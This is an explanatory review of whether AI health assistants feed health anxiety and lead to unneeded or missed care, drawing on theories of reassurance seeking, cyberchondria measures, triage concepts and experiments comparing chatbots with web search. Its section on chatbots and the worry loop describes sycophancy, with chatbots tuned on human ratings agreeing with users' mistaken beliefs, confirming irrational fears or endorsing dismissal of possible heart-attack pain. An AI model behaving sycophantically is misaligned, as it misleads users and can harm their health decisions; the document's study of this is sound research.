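# AI assistants, health anxiety and unneeded treatment

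## Health anxiety, triage and AI health assistants

AI health assistants are programs that answer people's questions about symptoms, test results and treatments. Most are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some can now book an appointment, request a prescription or order a product. It is an empirical question whether these assistants make people more worried about their health, and whether that worry leads to care or remedies people do not need. An assistant can also cause the opposite problem by reassuring people too readily, which can leave a serious illness undetected.

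Suppose a woman wakes at one in the morning with a headache. Most nights she would put it down to her pillow and go back to sleep, but tonight she types a question into her phone. "Headache at night" and "headache at night brain tumour" draw different replies. The answer she gets lists tension, dehydration and migraine, with tumours lower down. It may reassure her, or she may keep rereading the part about tumours. Then she has to decide whether to sleep, ring her doctor in the morning or go to hospital now. She may also buy painkillers, a magnesium supplement or a private scan before she puts the phone down.

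Researchers have mostly studied the steps from sensation to question, answer, worry, decision and purchase one at a time. Psychological theories deal with how a sensation becomes a worry and why checking may make the worry worse. In randomised experiments, people read an answer and report how anxious they feel. Search logs and surveys show what people ask and what they remember doing next. Auditors test the answers without involving worried people, using vignettes, which are written patient cases with an agreed correct answer. Studies of wearable devices concern people who are prompted by an alert instead of a sensation. Data on self-medication, the use of medicines or supplements without a clinician's advice, are relevant to the purchase, as are newer assistants that can place the order themselves. Clinical trials of reassurance test whether a normal test result ends the worry or only postpones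 it.

An answer might frighten the woman without changing what she does, or she might stay calm and buy the supplement because a chatbot recommended it. Evidence about worry is therefore weak evidence about treatment, and vice versa.

### Health anxiety and its diagnoses

Health anxiety is persistent worry about having or getting a serious illness, out of proportion to the medical evidence. Disproportion is part of the definition because some concern about one's body is useful. *Distribution of health anxiety in a general adult population* starts from the observation that people who deal with symptoms promptly are more likely to survive them. In the research review *Illness Anxiety Disorder*, Kikas, Werner-Seidler and colleagues (2024) accordingly treat health anxiety as a continuum from mild to severe, with a psychiatric diagnosis at the severe end.

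In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association replaced hypochondriasis with two diagnoses in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5. Illness anxiety disorder means at least six months of excessive worry about serious disease, with mild or no bodily symptoms, and either excessive checking or avoidance of medical care. Somatic symptom disorder means at least one distressing bodily symptom, with excessive thoughts, feelings or behaviour about it, for about six months or more. If the woman's headaches are trivial but she has feared a tumour since spring, illness anxiety disorder is the closer fit. Somatic symptom disorder fits better if the headaches are severe and disrupt her days, and she spends her evenings researching them. A single night of worry doesn't meet the criteria for either diagnosis. People can also have somatic symptom disorder without fearing disease, for instance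 when chronic pain dominates their lives, so the diagnosis only partly overlaps with health anxiety.

The distinction between illness anxiety disorder and somatic symptom disorder looks weak. *Illness anxiety disorder and somatic symptom disorder* (Kikas, Upton and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 118 health-anxious Australians recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. It compared 28 people who had the first disorder with 47 who had the second and found no significant difference in the course of the illness or in accompanying mental disorders, though the second group had more bodily symptoms, more chronic conditions and more health care visits. For research on AI assistants, a person's level of health anxiety is probably more informative than which of the two diagnoses they have.

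Kikas and colleagues report that estimates of the prevalence of health anxiety range from 2.1% to 13.1% of adults in the general population, and from 7% to 19.9% of patients in general practice and specialist clinics. Part of the sixfold spread in the general population probably comes from measurement. Researchers mostly rely on questionnaires such as the Health Anxiety Inventory, and nobody has yet established which score on the common ones indicates illness anxiety disorder.

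*Psychosocial and Clinical Correlates of Somatic Symptom Disorder* puts the prevalence of somatic symptom disorder in the general population at 6.4% to 17.4%, based on self-report questionnaires. *SSD-12 somatic symptom disorder scale* gives an average near 13% for the general population but a figure near 8% for primary care. This is surprising, since primary care patients should have more troubling symptoms than the general population. The population questionnaires may count too many people.

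Health anxiety has been rising for about three decades, in the community and in clinics, and the COVID-19 pandemic increased it further. ChatGPT was released to the public only at the end of 2022. A rise in health anxiety is therefore not evidence that chatbots contribute to it unless the rise sped up after they arrived, and even then the pandemic makes it harder to compare the periods before and after.

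Severe health anxiety is expensive, and Kikas and colleagues cite earlier work in which health-anxious people used health services at twice the rate of people who had medical conditions but no health anxiety. Not everyone with illness anxiety disorder seeks care often, though. Of the 28 people with the disorder in the 2026 study, 20 alternated between seeking care and avoiding it, seven mainly sought it and one mainly avoided it. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but an earlier study by some of the same researchers found the same pattern, with 61% alternating between the two. A frightening answer from an AI assistant could send such a person to the emergency department one month and keep them away from a clinic the next, so extra worry can lead to missed illness as well as unneeded care.

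### Cyberchondria and how researchers measure it

Cyberchondria is repeated online health searching that increases distress or worry. The word combines "cyber" and "hypochondriasis", but cyberchondria is not a diagnosis. Yang and Xu (2025), in *Impact of Cyberchondria on Health and Quality of Life*, add to the definition that the searching continues despite its bad consequences, and they class it as an abnormal pattern of behaviour.

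The standard measure is the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, which dates from 2014. Respondents rate 33 statements about their own searching, and the statements fall into five groups, or subscales:

- compulsion, where searching interrupts other activities;
- distress, where searching leaves the person upset;
- excessiveness, where the person looks up the same complaint over and over;
- reassurance seeking;
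- mistrust of medical professionals.

Reassurance seeking, a recurring topic in the literature on health anxiety, means repeatedly asking to be told that nothing is wrong. The relief this brings soon fades.

The mistrust subscale has caused problems. Its statements express trust in doctors, so researchers must reverse the scores to match the rest of the scale. More seriously, a person may distrust doctors without searching compulsively, and many compulsive searchers trust their doctors enough to keep going back. A 12-item version, published in 2019 with the original developers' involvement, leaves mistrust out. Powell and Calderon-Smith (2026), in *Trends in the Implementation of the Cyberchondria Severity Scale*, checked 117 studies published between 2019 and 2024 and found that 42 used the full scale, 38 used the short one and nearly all the rest used some other variant. A "high" cyberchondria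 score can therefore mean different things in different papers. The scale is also older than public chatbots, and its developers had web searching in mind. Someone who spends three hours in one conversation with a chatbot may not think that statements about searching apply to her.

Researchers also disagree about whether cyberchondria is distinct from health anxiety. Kikas and colleagues treat compulsive online searching as one behaviour of health-anxious people, alongside checking their blood pressure or asking a spouse for comfort. Yang and Xu keep the two apart, and their review excluded studies that measured cyberchondria only by measuring health anxiety. Cyberchondria scores also correlate with obsessive-compulsive symptoms, difficulty tolerating uncertainty and addictive behaviour, which supports the distinction, and other reviewers have asked whether cyberchondria is a behavioural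 addiction or a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its well-established correlation with health anxiety counts against the distinction. Some of that correlation surely comes from how cyberchondria is measured, because a scale with subscales for distress and reassurance seeking is bound to overlap with a measure of anxiety.

If searching is only a symptom of health anxiety, the quality of a chatbot mostly affects where anxious people take their questions. But if searching can become a problem in its own right, a badly designed assistant could create worry in people who had little to begin with. Existing studies cannot settle which view is right. All 87 in Yang and Xu's review were cross-sectional, meaning they measured everything at a single moment, so a correlation could arise because searching makes people anxious or because anxious people search. Only two of the 87 linked cyberchondria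 to people's use of health care, so there is little evidence on whether worry leads to treatment.

### Triage, its two errors and unneeded treatment

Triage is deciding what level of care a person needs and how soon. Nurses do this when patients arrive at an emergency department. A chatbot also does it whenever it tells someone to see a doctor this week, whether or not its makers intended it to.

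Over-triage means advising more care, or more urgent care, than the case warrants. If the woman has a dull ache across her forehead after three nights of too little sleep, and no other symptoms, an assistant that sends her to hospital at one in the morning has over-triaged her. Under-triage means advising less care, or less urgent care, than the case warrants. If her headache had peaked within a minute, it could come from bleeding around the brain, and she might die if the assistant told her to rest and wait until Monday.

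Under-triage and over-triage trade off against each other. An assistant that sends every headache to hospital will never under-triage one, so a low rate of missed emergencies means little unless the rate of false alarms is reported with it. Emergency services accept considerable over-triage because a missed bleed does far more harm than an unnecessary night in hospital. It is much less clear how much over-triage is reasonable for a program that answers millions of people, most of them with minor complaints.

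Clinicians ease the trade-off with safety-netting, which means telling a person which changes should make them seek care, and how soon. "Go to bed; if the pain suddenly becomes severe, or you feel confused or weak on one side, call an ambulance" lets the woman sleep and still guards against a rare emergency. But a list of danger signs also gives an anxious reader new sensations to watch for.

Unneeded treatment is care or a remedy whose expected benefit to the person does not exceed its expected harm and cost. Let *p* be the probability that the woman has something a brain scan would reveal, *B* the benefit of finding it now, and *C* the harm and cost of the scan, including the follow-up of any harmless abnormalities it finds. The scan is unneeded when *p* × *B* is no greater than *C*. Suppose, as an invented example, that *B* is 200 times *C*. The scan is then worth having only if her chance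 of serious illness is above one in 200, so a one-in-fifty chance that her headache has a serious cause would justify it, but a one-in-a-thousand chance would not.

A clear result does not show that a scan was unneeded, so a study that counts normal results as waste will overstate the waste. Relief also belongs in *B* if it lasts.

Advice is calibrated when the concern it expresses and the action it recommends match how likely the illness is and how much harm it could do. An assistant can get either one wrong. It might correctly recommend a routine appointment, but in language that keeps the user awake all night. Or it might talk soothingly about stress when it should tell the user to go to hospital now.

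### From search engines to agents

The woman could have put her question to four kinds of tool. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, now often under an AI-written summary, and leaves her to compare them. A rule-based symptom checker takes her through a fixed series of questions and applies rules written by its designers to identify possible causes and a level of urgency. A chatbot composes a single reply to whatever she types, using a large language model, a program that has learned to produce language from vast amounts of text. An agentic assistant answers her and also takes actions for her, such as booking or buying.

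Getting one reply instead of a list of pages changes what a user has to do. Alon and Levkovich (2026), in *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, reviewed 27 studies of people who put health questions to these tools. They argue that a single fluent answer draws attention away from where the information came from and towards how clear and confident it sounds. A single answer could either ease worry or increase it. A search page may list a tumour charity's website beside a forum thread about a misdiagnosis without showing which is more likely to apply, whereas a chatbot can at least rank the possibilities. But a chatbot also invites further questions.

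### How many people ask

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March 2026 and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. In the same period, 80% had asked a health professional and 68% had used a search engine. Some of those who used a search engine will have read AI-written summaries without counting it as AI use.

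A newer survey gives almost the same figure. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of the 3,488 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in June 2026 had ever used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. KFF's question covered the past year and Pew's had no time limit, so the two-point difference is not evidence of growth. A later KFF poll of 2,480 adults in May provides better evidence. It found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024 (KFF, 2026). NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the largest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. Older people are more likely to have a serious condition, so the right answer to a given question changes as the average age of users rises.

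For most people AI is still an addition to other sources. YouGov found that only 8% of Americans go to an AI tool first with a health question, compared with 24% who start with a search engine and 22% with a professional.

In the Pew survey, a quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF found that 16% used them for that decision. A quarter of US adults is more than 66 million people (West Health, 2026), so 15% to 16% means roughly 40 million have used AI for something close to triage.

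What they did next is harder to establish. In KFF's first poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but some of them already had an appointment and others would have gone anyway. Among the 42% who did not follow up, some got better without care and some could not afford the visit. Of all AI health users, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI.

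## Theories of why checking can increase worry

For some people, looking up a symptom keeps a worry going, even when the answer is true and should reassure them, such as that tension is the usual cause of a headache. The leading psychological explanation, a cognitive-behavioural model, predates the web. Salkovskis and Warwick (1986) proposed it in *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance* for patients whom doctors then called hypochondriacal. Kikas and colleagues describe it as the most widely tested theory of health anxiety and find broad support for its components.

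### The loop from sensation to returning doubt

The loop begins with a sensation, usually an ordinary one such as an ache, a cold or a side effect of a medicine. Warwick (1998), in *Cognitive therapy in the treatment of hypochondriasis*, adds that news about illness can start it, as publicity about AIDS did in the late 1980s. How the person interprets the sensation matters next. Someone with health anxiety who has a headache thinks at once of a brain tumour and overlooks tension or a hangover. Warwick traces this habit to beliefs formed earlier, often through illness in the family. People may believe that a physical symptom always means a physical illness, or that a doctor cannot know that nothing is wrong without running tests.

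The threatening interpretation makes the person anxious, and the anxiety makes her check. One of Warwick's patients had a severe headache and was 90% sure it was a brain tumour. She reread the section on brain tumours in her medical encyclopaedia and then tested her vision. Other patients press on a sore spot, weigh themselves, question their relatives or ask for another scan.

Checking often brings relief, but only briefly. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) describes an interview with a woman who felt thankful in the consulting room but, as soon as she left, thought of questions she would need another appointment to ask. Physical sensations also give people new reasons to worry. Anxiety causes palpitations and breathlessness, which are easy to mistake for further symptoms, and people who monitor their bodies closely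 notice sensations they would otherwise have missed.

Psychologists call the effect of the relief negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. The woman with the headache feels better seconds after she reads a comforting answer. The stronger urge to look next time comes later and is harder to connect with the reading. She also misses a chance to learn that the headache can pass without any checking. If she had put the phone down and slept, she might have woken without it. Salkovskis and Warwick likened reassurance to the rituals of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people repeat acts such as washing or checking a lock to relieve an intrusive fear.

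The original evidence was limited to two single-case experiments in the 1986 paper, both of which fitted the model. Warwick acknowledges that some psychiatrists reject the idea that repeated reassurance makes patients worse and recommend giving it regularly.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis later interviewed ten patients with health anxiety and ten with OCD. All ten with OCD said that reassurance usually made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. Yet eight of the ten with health anxiety sought it every day. The theory that people keep asking because reassurance brings relief does not easily explain why those who usually get no relief keep asking.

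*Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* (Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 25 studies and found that health searches sometimes calm people and sometimes frighten them, even people with high health anxiety. It proposes that the occasional relief keeps people searching through intermittent reinforcement, much as in gambling, and that a belief that the next search will work contributes. This proposal competes with an influential definition by Starcevic and Berle, under which anxious searching raises anxiety immediately. At the time of the review, nobody had followed the same people across several searches to test whether the effect alternates.

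TePoel and colleagues, whose work Schenkel and colleagues describe, surveyed the same people every two months. Among 4,564 people with lower health anxiety, an increase in searching predicted an increase in health anxiety two months later, and an increase in health anxiety likewise predicted more searching. Among 751 people with high health anxiety, neither predicted the other. Searching may therefore raise worry in people who start with little of it and only maintain it in people who already have a lot. This is a reason not to treat the loop between searching and worry as a problem only for patients, although surveys two months apart can't detect relief that lasts only minutes.

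### What intolerance of uncertainty adds

Intolerance of uncertainty, a lasting tendency to find the unknown threatening, helps explain why an accurate answer may not end a worry. Suppose an assistant persuades the woman that her chance of a tumour is one in 10,000, not one in 100 as she feared. Most people would stop checking there. But if she needs the chance to be zero, no honest answer about a headache can give her that. She keeps reading, and the more she reads, the more likely she is to find sources that disagree.

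A questionnaire study by Fergus, which Schenkel and colleagues summarise, fits this explanation. People who searched more often also reported more anxiety from searching, but only if they scored high on intolerance of uncertainty. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* reports that people with high intolerance of uncertainty also prefer web sources that look authoritative and mistrust health professionals, which would make a confident-sounding chatbot attractive to them.

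Other findings count against giving intolerance of uncertainty a central role. When Fergus and Spada also measured people's beliefs about their own worrying, such as the belief that they can't control it, intolerance of uncertainty was no longer separately associated with cyberchondria. In interviews by Halldorsson and Salkovskis, six of the ten OCD patients said they asked for reassurance to be certain. None of the ten health-anxious patients gave that reason, and five said they simply wanted to feel better. Twenty people are too few to settle the matter, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about theories of chatbot use, which have come largely from OCD specialists, because the same reply may serve a different purpose for someone with health anxiety.

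The interviewees also differed in where they wanted reassurance to come from. For those with health anxiety, ideal reassurance usually came from a doctor or a medical test, and some dismissed anything else almost as soon as they heard it. A chatbot's assurance that a headache is harmless may therefore do little to reassure someone who believes only a scan can prove it, and they may go on to ask for the scan.

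### Base-rate neglect and the headache calculation

A calm reader can also come away from an answer too worried because of base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to a cause's base rate when judging how likely that cause is. The base rate is how common the cause is among people with the same symptom, before anything else is known about the case.

Suppose that of 10,000 people with a headache like the woman's, one has a brain tumour and the other 9,999 have either tension or dehydration. The assistant lists tension, dehydration and brain tumour as possible causes. The list is accurate, but it omits how likely each one is. A reader who gives them equal weight will put her chance of a tumour at one in three, which is more than 3,000 times too high.

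An error of that size changes what she should do, by her own reasoning. In the earlier invented example, a scan was worth having only above a probability of one in 200. At one in 10,000, the scan's expected benefit is 2% of what would justify it. At one in three, the benefit appears to be about 67 times what would justify it, so she would be making a sensible decision based on a probability that is far too high.

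Few readers weigh the entries equally, and most know that tumours are rare, but knowing this vaguely may not be enough. If the woman gives the tumour a hundredth of the weight of each common cause, she estimates her chance of having one at one in 201. That is still about 50 times too high and almost exactly at the threshold for the scan.

Further details can mislead in the same way. She may read that tumour headaches tend to be worse in the morning, as hers is. If, again for illustration, half of people with tumours have this pattern and only 5% of other people with headaches do, then among 100,000 people with headaches, five of the 10 with tumours would have morning pain, but so would about 5,000 people without tumours. Her chance of having a tumour would rise tenfold, to about one in 1,000, and the scan would still not be worth having. A reader who notices only that the description fits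 her will think she has found the cause.

One of Warwick's therapy exercises worked partly on this error. The therapist asked the patient with the late-night headache to list the causes of headaches and pick the most common, and she chose tension. They then both tensed their faces and scalps for several minutes, until she developed a headache rather like the one that had frightened her. Her belief that she had a tumour fell from 90% to 50%, which was a large drop but still left her far too worried if her real chance was anything like one in 10,000.

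Stating how often a symptom has a serious cause should help a reader who has overestimated the risk. It should help much less if the reader accepts the figure but can't bear the possibility of being the rare case. The figure also has to match the symptoms, because the average for all headaches would be dangerously reassuring to someone with a sudden, severe headache.

### What chatbots may do to the loop

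In a 2026 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Ashley Golden and Elias Aboujaoude propose a model of how general-purpose chatbots might strengthen these processes in people with OCD or an anxiety disorder. They call the model transdiagnostic, meaning it applies across several disorders. Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist at Stanford, explained the reasoning to podcast host Stephanie Hepburn in *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, by the Yale researchers Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), presents a similar framework that specifies the mechanisms in more detail.

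A chatbot's constant availability removes the wait between feeling anxious and checking. A person who has to wait until the doctor's surgery opens may find that the fear has faded by morning. Therapists create such waits so that patients learn to calm down without outside help. Aboujaoude argues that once people have had instant relief, nothing slower will calm them the next time.

A chatbot can also answer the same question repeatedly without getting irritated. Someone who asks her partner for the fourth time whether the stove is off will meet irritation and will probably feel embarrassed. Aboujaoude calls this social friction, and a chatbot has none. Half of the health-anxious patients whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed said their requests for reassurance frustrated other people. But friction from other people only weakly limits these requests, since most of the patients kept asking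 or found somebody else when someone refused to reassure them.

A chatbot's tendency to agree can reinforce a user's threatening interpretation of a symptom. Developers tune chatbots on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so chatbots tend to side with the user even when the user is wrong. This is called sycophancy. A therapist would challenge the idea that a headache must be a tumour. Zaboski and colleagues give the example of a person who fears catching HIV from a door handle. A chatbot may accept the premise, discuss unlikely routes of infection in an even-handed tone and add some soothing words, leaving the person with the fear confirmed. Sycophancy can also reduce worry that is justified. If a user types that her chest pain is surely just stress, the chatbot may agree, and she may stay at home while having a heart attack. Predicting whether sycophancy will raise or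 lower worry therefore requires knowing what the user already believes.

Personalised answers can strengthen the relief that checking brings. A relative answers once or twice, in general terms, and sounds unsure, whereas a chatbot user can add details, rephrase the question and regenerate the reply until it fits her particular fear. Zaboski and colleagues compare this with the behaviour of herring gull chicks, which peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. They suggest that chatbot reassurance is similarly exaggerated because it sounds more certain than a person would. Aboujaoude also blames the confident, authoritative voice. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* notes that identical prompts can produce different answers. A user who asks twice to be sure may therefore get a second reply that casts doubt on the first, so relief would come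 only some of the time, as in intermittent reinforcement.

Availability and patience may explain why a chatbot could be worse than asking a husband or a doctor, but not why it would be worse than Google, since search engines have also been available at all hours for decades and don't tire either. To explain that difference, the theory has to rely on chatbots tailoring their replies to the user, agreeing with the user and giving a single confident answer. These features vary between products and change with updates. Zaboski and colleagues accept that, by their own account, a more hesitant model should do less harm.

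So far this is theory with some clinical observation behind it. Aboujaoude reports seeing the pattern in patients, though his most detailed case is about travel planning, not health. A perfectionist who used to spend three to four hours planning a business trip now spends 10 to 12 hours on it with a chatbot. Zaboski and colleagues state that no study has yet shown that reassurance from AI interferes with the learning that therapy depends on. They predict, among other things, that the urge to ask again returns sooner after a chatbot's answer than after a comparable answer from a person, and they list results that would prove them wrong, such as an interval that is the same or longer.

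### The rival prediction

A good personal answer might end the search. In interview studies that Schenkel and colleagues reviewed, people stopped searching when they found a cause that wasn't serious, learned of a remedy or cleared up what had confused them. They started new searches when the results were alarming or contradictory. A page of links is likely to contain contradictions. An assistant that asks how the woman has been sleeping, tells her how rare tumours are and names the changes that would mean she should go to hospital could give her what she needs in two minutes. *eHealth literacy in emergency care* mentions one study consistent with this, in which people were less anxious if Google steered them to physician-approved information or if they did not search at all.

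A short conversation would not show that the optimists are right, because both accounts predict that relief ends the search. They differ on what happens over the following hours and days. The optimists expect the woman to forget about the headache, while the loop predicts that she will pick up the phone again. An experiment that measures anxiety only once, right after a single answer, can't distinguish between the two.

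The loop also doesn't mean that assistants should never reassure people. Before Warwick's therapists withhold reassurance, they make sure that the patient has had adequate medical investigations and that nobody has missed an illness. The woman with the headache has had no examination, and her question may be the first report of a serious condition.

The accounts make these predictions about worry:

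| Account | After one answer | After many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance as a ritual (Salkovskis and Warwick) | Falls, then returns | Persists, and the urge to ask grows |
| Searching as an amplifier (Starcevic and Berle) | Rises | Rises further |
| Intermittent reinforcement (Schenkel and colleagues) | Falls on some occasions and rises on others | Persists, because the next answer might help |
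| Intolerance of uncertainty | Stays high if any doubt remains | Rises as the person finds more conflicting information |
| Base-rate neglect | Rises if the answer lists causes without frequencies | Falls once the person learns the frequencies, otherwise stays too high |
| Chatbot reinforcement (Golden and Aboujaoude; Zaboski and colleagues) | Falls quickly, unless the chatbot endorses the fear | Returns sooner than after human reassurance, with more repeat questions |
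| A good personal answer | Falls and stays down | Stays low, with few repeat questions |

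## Randomised experiments with search engines and chatbots

Surveys can't easily show whether looking up symptoms makes people anxious. Researchers can test this by choosing at random who searches and who doesn't, but few have done so. The two best-known studies of searching and worry seem to contradict each other.

### Searching with symptoms of one's own

In *Do Dr. Google and Health Apps Have (Comparable) Side Effects?*, Jungmann, Brand and colleagues (2020) gave 147 participants, nearly all of them students, real symptoms through a fast-breathing exercise that made them hyperventilate. Hyperventilating can cause dizziness, tingling fingers and a racing heart, which soon pass but can feel alarming. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to google the causes of the symptoms, look for a diagnosis with a medical app, or wait.

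People in both searching groups reported more negative emotion, more health anxiety and a stronger need to consult a doctor than people who waited. The app had a similar effect to Google. Like the app, a chatbot offers an assessment instead of a page of links, so this result is a reason to doubt that the format alone makes searching less upsetting. However, the experiment predates today's chatbots, so it can't show how people react to them.

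The finding about doctors is the most relevant to unneeded treatment. Searching made participants feel that they needed medical care, although hardly any of them can have needed it, because their symptoms had an obvious and temporary cause in the exercise they had just done. People who feel they need care may not make an appointment, though, and some of these students had surely forgotten about it by the evening.

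### Searching on behalf of an imagined relative

Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, found no such rise in worry among 5,000 US adults. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, all under 50 words, and imagined it was happening to a close family member. Participants named up to three likely diagnoses, chose a level of care from letting the problem get better by itself to calling an ambulance, and rated how anxious they would be. They then searched the internet, for 12 minutes on average, and answered the same questions again.

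Searching helped a little with diagnosis. Before searching, 49.8% of people had the right condition among their three guesses, and afterwards 54.0% did. The proportion who judged the urgency correctly barely changed, from 74.5% to 74.1%, and average anxiety was 3.3 on a five-point scale both before and after.

Only 13% of people changed their first answer on the level of care after searching the web. Of those, 311 went from wrong to right and 329 from right to wrong. Over-triage was already common in the first answers. Among people whose vignette called for no medical care, 31% wanted a doctor within a day or an ambulance. Under-triage was rarer, with 13% of those given an emergency choosing to wait a week or stay at home. Searching the web did not make either error noticeably more common, but it did not correct them either.

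This study randomly assigned only the vignette each person read, so it is not a randomised test of searching, although it sometimes appears alongside such tests. Everyone searched, and without a comparison group the study can't show how the ratings would have changed if people had put the vignette aside for 12 minutes.

### Why one study found worry and the other did not

One likely reason is that the students were reading about their own bodies. A racing heart is hard to ignore when a web page links it to heart disease, whereas the survey participants had no sensations to compare with what they read. The survey also asked how nervous they *would* be if a relative had the problem, which people can answer by judging how serious the case sounds, without feeling nervous. Their ratings rose with severity, from 2.6 for the mildest cases to 3.9 for emergencies. Levine and Mehrotra take this as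 a sign that participants were imagining the cases properly, but calm people rating the cases by seriousness would produce the same pattern.

The students were probably also more physiologically aroused when they started to search than people filling in an online survey for a small payment. Hyperventilation produces some of the same sensations as panic, and the cognitive-behavioural model predicts that someone in that state will read an ambiguous answer as a threat. Survey participants are more likely to read it as information.

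The two studies also used different comparisons, which may matter as much as the difference in participants. Jungmann and colleagues compared searchers with people who waited. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Clinical Psychological Science* reports that searching led to increased anxiety, but the waiting group probably calmed down as their dizziness wore off. Searchers could therefore have finished more anxious than that group without becoming more anxious than when they began. Levine and Mehrotra compared people's answers with their own earlier ones. If worry would have fallen from 3.3 to 3.0 without searching, the unchanged 3.3 would hide an effect of 0.3 points. In both studies, searching may have stopped worry from fading.

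An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If searching makes a fifth of people more anxious and another fifth less anxious by the same amount, the mean does not change.

*A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* (Martin, Quaye and colleagues, 2019) is more relevant because its participants were worried patients with new symptoms of their own. Some of the researchers worked at Google. The trial randomly assigned 300 patients with low-urgency complaints at two Baltimore emergency departments to one of three groups while they waited for a clinician. One group used Google with its health features, which showed physician-checked information about common conditions. Another used Google with those features switched off, and the third did not search.

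The patients rated their anxiety from 0 to 30. The median fell from 25 to 15 in the group with health features and by the same amount in the group that did not search. It stayed at 20 in the group with the features off. *eHealth literacy in emergency care* bases its report of lower anxiety on this trial, but that reading is too strong. Martin and colleagues reported tests of the change within each group but not of the difference between groups, and the group whose anxiety did not fall had started lower.

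The trial also provides little evidence that searching is harmless. Patients gave their second anxiety rating after seeing a clinician, who could easily have undone any effect of four minutes of searching. A rating taken just before they saw the clinician would have been far more useful. Almost half the patients had also looked up their symptoms before they arrived.

The results a search returns probably matter too. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions* describes a laboratory experiment in which Lauckner and colleagues varied the results that 274 people saw. Putting serious conditions ahead of benign ones made the emotional effects worse. This fits the idea that people judge how likely a cause is partly by its place on the page, and it means there may be no single answer to whether searching causes worry.

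No single experiment has yet varied whether people search or wait, whether the symptoms are their own or someone else's, and whether they are aroused or calm. Until one does, the hyperventilation study is better evidence of what happens when a frightened person looks something up, and the survey is better evidence of how the general public judges urgency when nothing is at stake.

### What people lose when they use a chatbot

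*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a large experiment on whether chatbots help the public judge symptoms. It measured participants' decisions but not their worry. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, each received up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a 20-year-old student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. They had to choose among five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice.

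The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's, so the experiment compares chatbots with ordinary searching.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

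Some of the information disappeared during the conversation, as the share of cases in which each model mentioned a relevant condition shows:

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The average across the three models fell 26 percentage points, from about 95% to about 69%. It fell at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so more than half of the loss happened after a relevant condition had appeared on the screen.

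The conversations show how the earlier loss happened. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them, and in 16 the opening message left out important information. Seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. People with no medical training don't know which details matter, and a doctor would have asked about them. Some users also narrowed the discussion by asking, for example, whether stress could be causing the symptoms.

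Two participants given the scenario of a bleed around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It correctly advised the first to seek emergency care but advised the second to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency because the two messages were so alike, but only the first mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a crucial clue to a bleed. The second participant left this out, and the model failed to ask about it. A severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention however it began, so the model's advice was poor even given what the participant had reported. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, also attributes the drop in accuracy to both the users and the models.

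The later loss is harder to explain. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant justified a choice by saying the AI had seemed confident, which is a poor guide if the model sounds equally confident about everything.

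Participants in every group of this experiment tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. GPT-4o users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The control group was more likely than chatbot users to name the dangerous "red flag" conditions. If chatbot users came away with fewer serious diseases in mind, they may have been less worried than people who searched, and less safe, but this is a guess because Bean and colleagues did not measure worry. People calmly doing a paid task may also underestimate urgency more than people in pain.

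### Whether newer chatbots close the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. One of the researchers addresses this objection in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, which acknowledges that AI moves faster than academic publishing. The objection is strong for the exact percentages but weaker for the overall pattern, because the older models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had all the facts. More medical knowledge could improve that figure very little. To help users more, newer models would have to get more facts from them and give conclusions that are easier to act on.

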